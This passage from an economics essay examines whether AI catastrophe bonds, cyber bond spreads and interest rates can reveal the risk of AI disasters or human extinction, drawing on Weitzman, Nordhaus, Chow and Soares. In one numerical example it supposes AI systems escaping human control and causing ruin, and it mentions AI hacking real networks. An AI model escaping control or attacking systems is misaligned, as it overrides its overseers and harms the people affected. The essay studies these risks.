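Suppose a fund buys $100 million of AI bonds that pay 12%, and a disaster that wipes them out would also make AI shares fall by 40%. To recover the full $100 million, the fund has to sell $250 million of shares short. If those shares return 5% a year more than cash on average, the short sale costs an average of $12.5 million a year. The bonds earn $12 million a year and lose an average of $2 million, so the hedged fund loses $2.5 million a year on average. Shares pay more than cash largely because they fall at bad times, and a fund that passes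 that risk to others gives up the reward for bearing it.

The fund could afford a smaller hedge. Short sales of $62.5 million would cost about $3.1 million a year and recover $25 million after the disaster. The fund would still earn about $6.9 million a year on average but would bear three-quarters of the loss.

The hedge also adds a danger. If AI does well and the shares rise by 60% in a year, the full short position loses $150 million. The fund's broker will demand cash as the losses grow, but the fund's $100 million is in the bond's collateral account and few other investors want to buy the bond. The fund could have to close the hedge before the disaster it was meant to cover. Buying put options instead, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price, would limit the hedge's losses to the cost of the options. That cost would also have to come out of the 12%, and the sellers would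 charge for the risk of the same crash.

Timing is another problem. Shares would fall within hours of a disaster, but a bond that depends on a court's decision might not pay out for years. The fund would have to close its short position and hold the profit in reserve, or keep the position open and risk a recovery in prices.

The hedge works best for funds that already bet against AI shares because they think the shares are overpriced. These funds lose money while AI prospers, and the bond would pay them income in those years. A handful of them could probably buy an entire $500 million bond. To hedge $100 billion of cover the same way, funds would have to short $250 billion of AI shares, and other investors would have to buy those shares and take on the risk of a crash.

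## Reading the price as a forecast

An outsider who knows only that a bond pays a 12% spread has to estimate its expected loss by guessing the multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss. A multiple of 10 gives an expected loss of 1.2%, 5 gives 2.4%, and 2 gives 6%. All three multiples are realistic. Beazley's first cyber bonds paid more than 10 times their expected loss, one class of its 2025 deal paid about 5 times, and the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid less than 2 times.

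To estimate the loss investors expect from a bond, we can divide what it pays by a multiple taken from other bonds, since the bond's own multiple just returns the model's estimate. The result depends on which other bonds we use. Class B of Beazley's 2025 deal paid 9%. According to Artemis, that quarter's cyber bonds paid an average of 6.49 times their expected loss, and the whole catastrophe bond market paid 2.44 times. The cyber average implies an expected loss of 1.4% for Class B, close to the model's 1.31%, while the market average implies 3.7%. The lower figure depends on investors broadly believing cyber models, and the higher one on their charging no more for bearing cyber risk than hurricane risk. We can't tell from prices alone which assumption is right.

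A spread gives a rough ceiling on the loss investors expect, because few would accept 9% a year on a bond they expected to lose 10% a year. AI bonds could be an exception, because a fund that has bet heavily against AI shares would profit from a disaster and so might accept a spread below the expected loss.

### Market-implied and real-world probability

The real-world probability of a disaster is how often it would happen if the same year were repeated many times. The market-implied probability is the probability at which the bond's price would be fair to an investor who cared only about the average outcome. For a bond that loses either everything or nothing each year, the market-implied probability roughly equals the spread, so a 12% spread implies a probability of about 12%.

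The two differ because investors value money more after a disaster that has also hurt their other assets. If q is the market-implied probability and k is again the value of an extra dollar after the disaster compared with one in a normal year, the real-world probability is

p = q ÷ (q + k × (1 − q)).

With the same assumption about investors' dislike of risk as before, a 12% spread could mean any of these:

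| Fall in the investor's other wealth | k | Real-world probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 9.0% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 1.7% |

Charges for tied-up capital and illiquidity would lower every figure in the last column.

A trader pricing a second contract on the same event can use the 12%, because buyers of that contract will want the same extra payment. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster needs the real-world probability. A headline reporting a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe based on market prices would confuse the 12% with that probability.

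The spread can also rise without AI becoming more dangerous. Suppose pension funds buy so many AI shares that a disaster would cost them 50% of their wealth instead of 30%. Even if the real-world probability stayed at 4.5%, the spread would have to rise from 12% to 27%.

### Comparing prices

Comparing two prices is more reliable than interpreting one, because any charge that both prices contain cancels out.

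The simplest comparison is between one bond's spread just before and after a piece of news. Suppose a cyber bond has an expected loss of 1.8% and a spread of 9%. Researchers reveal a dangerous new hacking tool, and within days the spread is 12%, while hurricane bonds haven't moved. If investors still charge 7.2 percentage points above the expected loss, the expected loss has risen to 4.8%. If that charge grows in proportion to the expected loss, the expected loss has risen only to 2.4%. Investors think the risk has increased, but their estimate could have risen by a third or nearly tripled.

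This works only over short periods, because the supply of capital changes too. The average catastrophe bond spread fell from 11.31% in January 2023 to 5.61% in early May 2026, according to Insurance Insider's *bond sponsors adding soft market features while spreads hold up*. Sponsors were also adding terms that favoured them, so two bonds with equal spreads could expose investors to different risks.

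Investors' spreads can also be used to compare two sponsors, provided their bonds have the same trigger. If two AI developers sold bonds on the same day with the same layer, maturity and definition of a disaster, and one paid 10% and the other 14%, investors would probably consider the second developer riskier. That ranking could help a customer choose between them, even if nobody knew either developer's true probability of disaster. It isn't completely reliable, since large and experienced sponsors tend to get lower spreads. Beazley and the insurer Chubb both sold cyber bonds in late 2025, but the gap between their spreads doesn't show whose customers are safer, because Beazley's covered single events and Chubb's covered a year's total losses.

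Comparing spreads across layers can help separate how often investors expect disasters from how large they expect them to be. Class A of Beazley's 2025 deal starts to lose money when one event costs Beazley $1 billion, which had a modelled probability of 0.98% a year when the bond went on sale, according to Artemis. The lowest layer starts to lose money at $500 million, which had a modelled probability of 2.33% a year. In the model, about 42% of the events that pass $500 million also pass $1 billion. Suppose news about AI raised Class A's spread from 7% to 9%, but the lowest layer's only from 10.5% to 11%. That would suggest investors expected larger events but little change in how often they happened. If both spreads rose by two points, investors might expect more frequent events, or they might be charging more for cyber risk in general.

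### How to take a reading

A careful reading of the news in a bond's price would go roughly like this:

1. Find the spread on the bond a few days before the news and a few days after it, using actual trades where possible.
2. Subtract the change over the same days in hurricane and earthquake bonds with similar expected losses.
3. Check whether the bond's attachment point, contract terms or model changed in between.
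4. Look at other layers, and at other sponsors with the same trigger.
5. Calculate the change in expected loss once with fixed charges and once with proportional charges, and report both.

The first step requires enough trading. According to Artemis, cyber bonds of the main type, sold to large institutions under an American rule called 144A, totalled only $1.235 billion at the end of 2025. Artemis' *Bid-heavy demand, tightening cat bond spreads persisted in secondary market* reports that even in the much larger market for all catastrophe bonds, trading of existing bonds had long quiet spells that year. The average yield rose and fell largely with how much cash investors held. Cyber bonds hardly traded at first, although Brittany Baker, a vice president at the modelling firm CyberCube, later told Artemis that funds had begun trading them.

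In a thin market, a price drop caused by one seller's need for cash can look like a response to new information about risk. For a bond with two years left, a 3-percentage-point rise in the spread corresponds to a price drop of about 6%. A fund that has to sell quickly might accept a discount of that size even if the bond's risk hasn't changed.

The price should also reflect the views of several independent investors. Evans (2026), in *MembersCap launches cat bond fund*, reports that a single investment firm was the sole investor in a recent contract covering both natural catastrophes and cyber events. The price of that contract contains one firm's opinion. A dozen investors aren't necessarily much better if they all rely on the same model. If n investors' errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

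n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent investors. With 12 investors and a correlation of 0.8, the result is about 1.2. If they use different models and the correlation falls to 0.2, it is 3.75. This is the main reason to want more than one model behind a price, even if none of the models is very good.

Investors with the lowest estimates of the risk have the most influence on the price. Suppose five funds have $50 million each and require spreads of at least 6%, 8%, 10%, 14% and 20% on an AI bond. A $100 million bond sells at 8%, because the first two funds buy all of it. The other three don't buy, and they can't easily short a catastrophe bond. A $200 million bond would have to pay 14%. The funds' opinions are the same in both cases, so a small first AI bond could make the risk look much lower than most investors think it is.

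### What happened after Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 should have been a good test of whether cyber bond prices respond to news about AI, because the model's hacking ability was a large and sudden change and the bonds already existed.

Average catastrophe bond spreads did rise that month, by 4.5% in relative terms. But they had been rising since February, and Artemis' *Cat bond market yield hits 9.3%* attributes the increase to the season. Investors usually want higher spreads as the Atlantic hurricane season approaches. Someone who compared only the end of March with the end of April could have mistaken the increase for a reaction to Mythos.

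Even a real reaction in cyber bonds would barely have moved market-wide figures, because these bonds make up only about 2% of the market. If every cyber bond's spread had doubled from 9% to 18%, the market's average spread would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the ordinary seasonal rise of about 0.24 points in April.

New cyber bonds could have provided clearer evidence, but no 144A cyber bond had come to market in 2026 by early September, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). The year's only cyber bond until then was a cloud outage bond that Hannover Re sold in March, before the announcement. Beazley returned to the market in late November.

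Baker attributes the pause to traditional reinsurance becoming cheap enough that insurers didn't need bonds, and says investors wanted more bonds than sponsors supplied. CyberCube sells models to this market and has an interest in sounding confident about it, but the timing supports Baker's explanation over the idea that Mythos frightened investors away, since the pause had begun months before Mythos. Investors also still wanted catastrophe risk in general. *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026* (Evans, 2026) describes a market heading for its busiest year ever.

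Reinsurers kept cyber cover cheap for months after the Mythos announcement. But we can't tell from the low price whether they thought Mythos hardly changed the chance of a catastrophe or simply had capital to spare.

People in the industry disagreed about the danger. In April the chief executive of Arch, a large insurer and reinsurer, warned that Mythos could greatly increase the speed, scale and systemic nature of cyber losses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (2026). In July S&P Global reported that AI had so far affected cyber claims mostly through more convincing phishing emails and deepfakes. Man Group argues that existing cyber bonds can withstand Mythos because they cover single events and have high attachment points, which give them "meaningful insulation" from more advanced AI models (Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds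 and insurance-linked securities news*). Man Group benefits if investors stay calm, because it runs a catastrophe bond fund (Artemis' *Man AHL launches awaited UCITS strategy, the Man Systematic Cat Bonds fund*).

Its argument is still good for many kinds of attack. Suppose criminals' use of AI raises the number of attacks on Beazley's customers from 10 a year to 50, and each attack costs Beazley $20 million. Beazley's yearly loss rises from $200 million to $1 billion, but investors in its bonds lose nothing because no single event comes near $500 million. Some bonds take an even larger event to trigger. Artemis reports that a Swiss Re bond from 2023 starts to pay when one event costs the whole industry $9 billion. That is about three times the insured loss from NotPetya.

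But the features that protect investors also make these bonds a poor gauge of AI risk. In the example, cyber losses have increased fivefold, yet investors have no reason to reprice the bond. An analyst who concluded from the steady price that AI hadn't made hacking worse would be wrong.

Man Group's argument is weaker if AI makes one very large event more likely, as Arch's chief executive seems to fear. The contract's definition of an event then matters. If 40 criminal gangs use the same AI model to attack 40 different software flaws in one week, Beazley would prefer to count one event and investors 40. The price of the bond has to include a guess about which count would prevail.

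Chubb's 2025 bond is better for looking at the effect of many smaller attacks, because it was the first 144A cyber bond to cover the sum of a year's losses. AM Best would have expected investors to charge more for this, but Artemis reports that the multiple was only 5.4, down from 6.7 on Chubb's earlier single-event bond. Chubb sold the bond before Mythos, so the sale price can't reflect that news. Prices in later trades could, provided the contract counts attacks of ordinary size towards the total.

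Average spreads across the whole catastrophe bond market do not measure the risk from AI, because most of the market covers natural disasters. A Florida hurricane bond loses nothing when an AI agent breaks into a company. Evans reported in *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (2026) that average spreads reached that low in October, during a year in which AI systems broke into the networks of real companies. The low spreads are evidence of plentiful capital and, at most, of investors' confidence about the weather.

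The multiple on Beazley's fifth bond could easily mislead. Suppose the modellers respond to Mythos by raising the expected loss of a layer from 1.31% to 2%, and investors raise the spread from 9% to 11%. The multiple falls from 6.9 to 5.5, so investors seem less worried even though they are charging more. The opposite problem arises if a bond's expected loss comes from a model that leaves out the new tools. A higher multiple may then simply mean that investors have added the missing risk themselves. CyberCube plans the next major version of its catastrophe model for mid-2027, according to Artemis.

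### What a failed sale reveals

Reti and Weil argue in AI Frontiers that even a failed attempt to sell an AI catastrophe bond would be informative. If professional investors refused to take on a developer's risk at any price the developer was willing to pay, the public would learn that people with money at stake were worried.

Trout and colleagues are more sceptical about price discovery. They reply that investors know far less about the systems than developers do, and that a bond doesn't remove the need for costly technical assessment. Like Weil, however, they want catastrophe bonds for extreme AI losses. Weil is also one of the many contributors to their report, though contributors need not endorse everything in it.

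Trout and colleagues cite two surveys that support their doubts about outsiders' knowledge. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys used different standards and covered different groups. Still, underwriters may be too optimistic even though they can question their customers directly, and a bond fund with a prospectus and two weeks to decide probably won't judge the risk any better.

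Assessment is also expensive when each investor does its own. Suppose ten funds each consider buying $10 million of a $100 million AI bond, and each spends $300,000 on engineers and lawyers. Together they spend $3 million, which adds a percentage point a year to the cost of a three-year bond. Funds could save this money by copying the first bidder, but the price would then reflect only that bidder's research. One trusted assessor working for all ten funds would cost a tenth as much. The funds' errors would then be highly correlated, but one good assessment is probably worth more than ten superficial ones.

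When investors can't tell safe developers from risky ones, even a safe developer may be unable to sell a bond. For example, if half of all developers have an expected loss of 1% and the other half 5%, the average is 3%. Investors who want 5 times the expected loss will ask everyone for 15%. The safe developers will pay no more than 8%, so they withdraw. Investors then know that the remaining developers are risky and ask for 25%, but those developers will pay only 20%, so no bond sells.

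There are plenty of other reasons why a sale might fail:

- The developer may find cheaper cover elsewhere, as cyber insurers did in 2026.
- Investors may not trust the wording of the trigger. One reader of AI Frontiers asked whether an AI system would count as controlling money held in the name of a person who did its bidding.
- A fund's rules may not allow it to buy AI risk. Some investors are still adding cyber risk to their mandates, years after the first cyber bonds.
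- Funds may have little cash left after a bad hurricane season.
- Investors may own so many AI shares that they don't want any more exposure to the industry.
- The developer may not want to pay much. If a disaster would bankrupt it anyway, most of the benefit of the cover goes to victims and not to its shareholders.

A failed sale has so many possible causes that it is only weak evidence that the developer is dangerous. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that a sale would fail 90% of the time for a dangerous developer and 70% of the time for a safe one. A failed sale would raise the probability that the developer is dangerous from 50% to only 56%, while a successful sale would lower it to 25%. With these invented numbers, success is much more informative than failure because other obstacles usually block the sale even when the developer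 is fairly safe.

Reti and Weil's claim would be stronger if the bank running the sale published the bids. A bond that attracted no offers at any spread probably had a problem with its wording or with funds' rules. One that attracted $20 million at 12% and the full $100 million at 25% could have sold, but the developer refused to pay that much. Banks don't normally publish bids, but a regulator that wanted to learn from AI bonds could require it.

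The best evidence would come if two developers offered bonds with the same trigger, layer and spread in the same week, and one sold out while the other found no buyers. A shortage of cash, bad wording or a general dislike of AI risk would have affected both bonds, so none of these could easily explain the difference. Customers of the developer whose bond didn't sell would have good reason to ask what had put investors off.

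## When ruin makes the price uninformative

Even if two developers sold bonds with identical terms, customers could learn from the prices only about the losses those bonds cover. Damage above the top of the layer doesn't affect the payout. A larger disaster would also bankrupt the developer, so it has little reason to insure against one. The worst disasters would leave nobody able to pay, or nobody who cares about being paid, so even a well-informed investor has no reason to charge for them.

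### Losses above the top of the layer

A bond's expected loss does not depend on the part of the exceedance curve above its exhaustion point. The hypothetical bond that covers losses from $500 million to $600 million loses its whole principal whether a disaster causes $600 million in losses or $6 trillion. Suppose investors learned that every AI failure above $600 million would now cost trillions, but that these failures were no more frequent than before. They might charge more for correlation, because their other assets would lose more value, but the bond's expected loss would stay the same.

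Analysts can try to extend the curve beyond the highest layer. Suppose that bonds on total AI losses imply a 2% yearly chance of losses above $1 billion and a 0.4% chance of losses above $10 billion. A tenfold larger loss is then five times rarer, and if that pattern continues, the chance of losses above $10 trillion is 0.0032%. If the chance of losses above $10 billion were 0.2% instead, a tenfold larger loss would be ten times rarer, and the same calculation would give 0.0002%. Halving one estimate therefore changes the answer 16-fold, and estimates based on bond prices are often wrong by more than a factor of two. The method also assumes that the largest disasters are bigger versions of smaller ones, but a loss of control could have causes that no $1 billion failure shares.

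Most of the expected loss may lie in the part of the curve that nobody prices. Private cover is likely to end at roughly $50 billion. If the first of those curves continued up to $100 trillion, the part below $50 billion would account for only about 7% of the expected loss above $1 billion.

### A developer that would go bankrupt anyway

Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Such a disaster would cost its shareholders $20 billion and leave the victims to bear the other $80 billion. A $20 billion policy would do nothing for the shareholders, because the money would go to the victims and the company would still be bankrupt. A $100 billion policy would save the company, but even with no markup the premium would be $1 billion a year, while the shareholders' average loss without it is only $200 million a year. They would do better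 to buy no cover against this disaster. Cover is useful to them only for damage the company could have paid for itself, so they have no reason to buy more than $20 billion of it.

Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't take more than it owns. Trout lists this problem among the distortions that determine whether insurance reduces harm, and in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes existential risk as "an extreme judgment-proof problem", since few people, if any, would be left to hold accountable after such a catastrophe.

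The amount of cover a developer buys may therefore reflect its wealth more than its risk. An equally dangerous developer with $5 billion of assets would want at most a quarter as much. The larger developer's share price has the same limitation, because shareholders lose $20 billion whether the damage is $100 billion or $10 trillion. A law requiring more cover would put a price on more of the damage, but only up to the amount insurers and investors could pay.

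### Why ruin cancels out of the spread

Insurers and investors might have enough money on paper and still be unable to make a useful payment. Human extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse of the courts and the currency would affect a bondholder in much the same way.

Compare two ways to invest a dollar for a year. A Treasury bill promises 4%. A catastrophe bond promises 4% plus a spread, s, and loses everything if a covered disaster happens. Let π be the probability of ruin, which makes both investments worthless. If ruin doesn't happen, the chance of a covered disaster is 2%. An investor who cares only about the average outcome is indifferent between the two when

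(1 − π) × 0.98 × (1.04 + s) = (1 − π) × 1.04.

The factor 1 − π appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

0.98 × (1.04 + s) = 1.04.

The spread is therefore about 2.1%, whether the probability of ruin is 0.1% or 20%. Investors who knew the exact probability would still bid 2.1%, so better research wouldn't change the spread.

The result doesn't require investors to be indifferent to risk. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive a general version using the stochastic discount factor, which measures how much an extra dollar in each possible future is worth to investors today. The factor is zero after extinction. When two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which the factor is above zero, so the probability of extinction cancels out. The probability of a world so rich that everybody already had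 everything they wanted cancels out too, because an extra dollar would also be worthless there.

### Partial ruin and shared causes

The cancellation is exact only if both investments become worthless. The table shows how the spread changes if some value survives. "Value" here means what a payment is worth to the investor, so a Treasury bill that pays in full after prices have doubled keeps half its value.

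| What happens in the disaster | Spread if its probability is 0.1% | Spread if its probability is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bill keeps its full value, bond is worthless | 2.2% | 28.7% |
| Bill keeps half its value, bond is worthless | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Bill keeps a tenth of its value, bond is worthless | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Both are worthless | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Both keep half their value | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The first row is an ordinary insured catastrophe, and the spread responds strongly to its probability. The response shrinks as the Treasury bill loses value, because the investor gives up less by holding the bond instead. In the last row, the disaster doesn't trigger the bond but halves the value of everything, for example through inflation. A higher probability of that disaster slightly lowers the spread.

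An extra dollar is worth more to investors who have lost other wealth, so the spread for a disaster of a given probability rises with its severity up to a point. Beyond that point, payments begin to lose their value, and a disaster that would cause complete ruin has no effect on the price.

Investors cannot infer the probability of ruin from the spread alone, even if the bond covers smaller disasters with the same cause. Suppose AI systems sometimes escape human control, and each escape either causes a covered disaster that wipes out the bond or ends in ruin. If escapes happen in 2.2% of years and one in ten ends in ruin, the yearly probability of ruin is about 0.2% and the spread is 2.1%. If they happen in 17% of years and nine in ten end in ruin, the yearly probability of ruin is about 15%, but the spread is still 2.1%.

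An analyst who knew what share of escapes end in ruin could tell these cases apart, but nobody knows that share, and it could change as AI systems become more capable. Suppose escapes still happen in 2.2% of years, but the share that end in ruin rises from one in ten to one in two. Ruin becomes five times as likely, yet the spread falls from 2.1% to 1.2%, because fewer escapes end in a loss that investors would survive. An outsider who measured danger by the spread would conclude that AI had become safer.

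### What people would pay to avoid ruin

People may care enormously about a disaster that has no effect on the spread. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that under some conditions the calculated value of protection against catastrophe has no upper limit, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

The theorem concerns how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future:

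value of a sure future unit = β × average of C^(−η).

C is future consumption as a share of today's, β is a discount for waiting, and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level.

The probability of each fall in consumption has to be estimated from limited data. Suppose consumption growth follows a normal distribution with an unknown spread. An analyst who estimates the spread from past observations has to allow for error in that estimate, so the forecast follows a Student t-distribution. This is almost the same as the normal distribution in the middle, but its tails are much fatter. More observations make the tails thinner, but never thin enough to make the average finite.

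As a simplified example, suppose consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a 0.2% chance of falling to a hundredth and a 0.04% chance of falling to a thousandth. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption in those three cases is worth 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 times as much as it is today. Multiplying each value by its probability gives contributions to the average of 1, 20 and 400. Each disaster is a fifth as likely as the one before but adds 20 times as much to the average.

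To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on how much people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of death. If they value their lives at 100 times their yearly consumption, which is roughly in line with studies of individual risks, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If the figure for a whole civilisation is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. Any fall below the floor counts as a fall to the floor, so in the simplified example the total is 25 with the higher floor and 421 with the lower one. The dismal theorem is that the answer grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises, however much data the analyst has. Weitzman adds that other measures, such as what people would pay to avoid the uncertainty, behave much the same way.

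William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters. But Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, argued that the theorem's conditions rule out many uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains that it needs both a very fat tail and a utility function that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. In a simplified version, suppose the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to C^k. Average utility is then finite only if

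2 + k − η > 0.

It is finite when η is 2.5 and k is 1.5, although the tail is fat, but not when η is 3.5 and k is 1.

Nordhaus also thinks the assumption about utility is unrealistic. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. A society with Weitzman's original utility function would pay that even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also examined historical collapses in consumption in two databases and found that the tails were not fat enough for the theorem to apply. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes, however terrible, don't help anybody choose between policies.

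In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) points out that Nordhaus uses the same family of utility functions in all his own models. If these functions are unreliable for extreme outcomes, so are the policy recommendations that Nordhaus draws from the models.

I think Nordhaus is right that willingness to pay is finite, and Weitzman is right that its size depends heavily on assumptions about events nobody has observed. The historical databases are also little help with extinction, since they contain only disasters that left survivors to record them.

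The bond market can miss the value of preventing extinction even when that value is finite. Weitzman's utility function with the 1% floor implies that people would give up about 9% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.1% chance of extinction that year, and about 95% to avoid a 20% chance. The spread on the catastrophe bond is 2.1% in both cases. A catastrophe bond moves money into the years when a disaster happens, which helps only if people survive to spend it. Preventing extinction is valuable because it keeps people alive, and no payment after the event can reflect that value.

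A low bond price is therefore no argument against spending more on prevention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society spends far too little on AI safety research, even under fairly conservative assumptions about how much people gain from extra consumption. This finding comes from a welfare model that takes the probability of ruin as an input, and catastrophe bonds can't provide that probability.

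### Interest rates as a signal

Ruin cancels out of the spread because the bond and the Treasury bill pay on the same date. But the risk of ruin raises the safe rate, because people can spend a dollar today instead of saving it, and today's dollar is useful even if ruin comes next year. The safe rate in the earlier example therefore wouldn't stay at 4%: if savers want 4% when there is no risk of ruin, they would want 1.04 ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 30% when the risk is 20%. The catastrophe bond's spread would rise only to 2.7%, and only because the same 2% risk would apply to a larger promised payment.

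Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to forecast transformative AI. Their argument starts from a standard equation in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. If extinction becomes more likely, ρ rises. People see less point in saving, so borrowers have to offer them a higher interest rate.

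Rapid growth also raises interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years would rather spend now, while they are poorer. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. That is almost the same rate as in the example with a 20% chance of ruin, so a very high interest rate could mean that investors expect either rapid growth or ruin.

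A fall in share prices could reflect either a risk of extinction or an expectation of rapid growth. The risk of extinction should lower prices, but Chow and colleagues show that rapid growth could raise or lower them, because it increases future profits but also raises interest rates, which reduce the present value of those profits. Investment by AI companies is evidence about growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But a company's choice between building a data centre and buying a Treasury bill depends on what it expects if people survive, because both would be worthless after extinction.

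In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of minus 2.4% in autumn 2021. They concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI for decades or were badly wrong. By their rough estimate, investors who spotted such a mistake could make $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone.

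The evidence that growth raises interest rates is reasonably good. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, and many of the growth periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than data points in the charts. The academic version adds surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, which show a similar relationship.

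Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on extinction risk, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that interest rates would respond, because one person's shorter life hardly affects the total supply of savings.

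An investor who expects extinction also has trouble profiting from that view. If the 30-year real rate rises from 2% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about 44% of its value, so betting against such a bond could be very profitable. But the bet pays off only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the profit. Someone who expects a sudden extinction that nobody else foresees can gain only by borrowing and spending now, and would have to repay the debt if they were wrong.

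A lesser disaster could push interest rates the other way. If people expect to survive but become poorer, they save more as a precaution, and rates fall. If investors become more worried about both extinction and severe but survivable disasters, the two effects might cancel out and leave rates unchanged. The signal is also small unless the danger is great. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years averages about 1% a year and would add only about one percentage point to the ten-year rate. Ordinary changes in the economy or in central bank policy can move the rate that much.

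The link between growth and interest rates also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brings new products, people might stay as keen to save as before so that they can buy them. How AI's gains are shared also matters. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In one, people race to invest before AI replaces their labour, which drives interest rates up. In the other, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors influence interest rates the most, so rates should still rise if the gains go to a small elite.

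So far, investors' reactions to AI news don't fit the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates when leading laboratories released major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their estimates of when general AI would arrive. The results were statistically stronger for the 15 trading days on each side of a release than for longer periods.

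Under the simplest version of their model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of either extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to about 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%. That is hard to reconcile with a long-term real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

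Andrews and Farboodi used the cancellation result to test whether ruin could explain the fall. They compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones that pay on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability can't alter the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds maturing in about nine years or more, so beliefs about extinction or unlimited abundance can't be the whole explanation. Other possible explanations, which the data can't distinguish, include wealthy investors saving their gains from AI and faster growth making American government debt safer.

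Faster expected growth hasn't clearly raised interest rates either. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in rates. Unlike a catastrophe bond's spread, interest rates can in principle respond to the prospect of ruin, but nobody can yet separate that response from other influences on rates.

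### Paying people in advance

If payment after extinction is worthless, a developer could pay people beforehand. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), argues in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* that AI developers should have to buy permission from everyone whose life they put at risk, much as a factory might pay its neighbours for the right to pollute. More reckless developers would pay more, which would give them a reason to be careful even though no court could punish them after a catastrophe.

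With the utility function used above, a person would want about 11% of a year's consumption to accept a 0.1% chance of extinction that year. If the world's 8 billion people consume an average of $10,000 each, compensating all of them would take about $9 trillion a year. For a 0.001% chance, the total would still be about $80 billion. For a 0.5% chance, people would want their consumption doubled. Above about 1%, even unlimited consumption would not be enough compensation in this model.

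Different people would also ask for different amounts. A rich person gains less from extra money and might refuse any offer, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. Without such a rule, a government would have to set the payment, which would then look more like a tax than a voluntary trade. Children and future generations couldn't agree to a price in either case.

Advance payment gives developers an incentive to be careful, but the government would also need an estimate of the probability of extinction, which the catastrophe bond market can't provide. Soares suggests that large prediction markets might help society notice the danger. But an ordinary bet on extinction has the same flaw as the bond, because the winner can never collect. If experts disagreed tenfold about the probability, they would also disagree roughly tenfold about how much developers should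 pay, at least for small risks.

Soares would let developers borrow against their future success, which could weaken even that incentive. A developer might promise everyone a share of the vast wealth AI would create and claim this more than covered the risk. It would need little money today, and it would never have to pay if the project ended in extinction. A requirement to pay in cash would be much harder to evade, but it could block a project with a small chance of disaster and a large chance of making everyone better off.

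Soares offers the idea as a principle rather than a worked-out policy, and doubts that the world could carry it out. In practice, he proposes that governments agree to shut down AI development and enforce the shutdown until people understand the technology much better.

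## Who can carry the losses that markets will not

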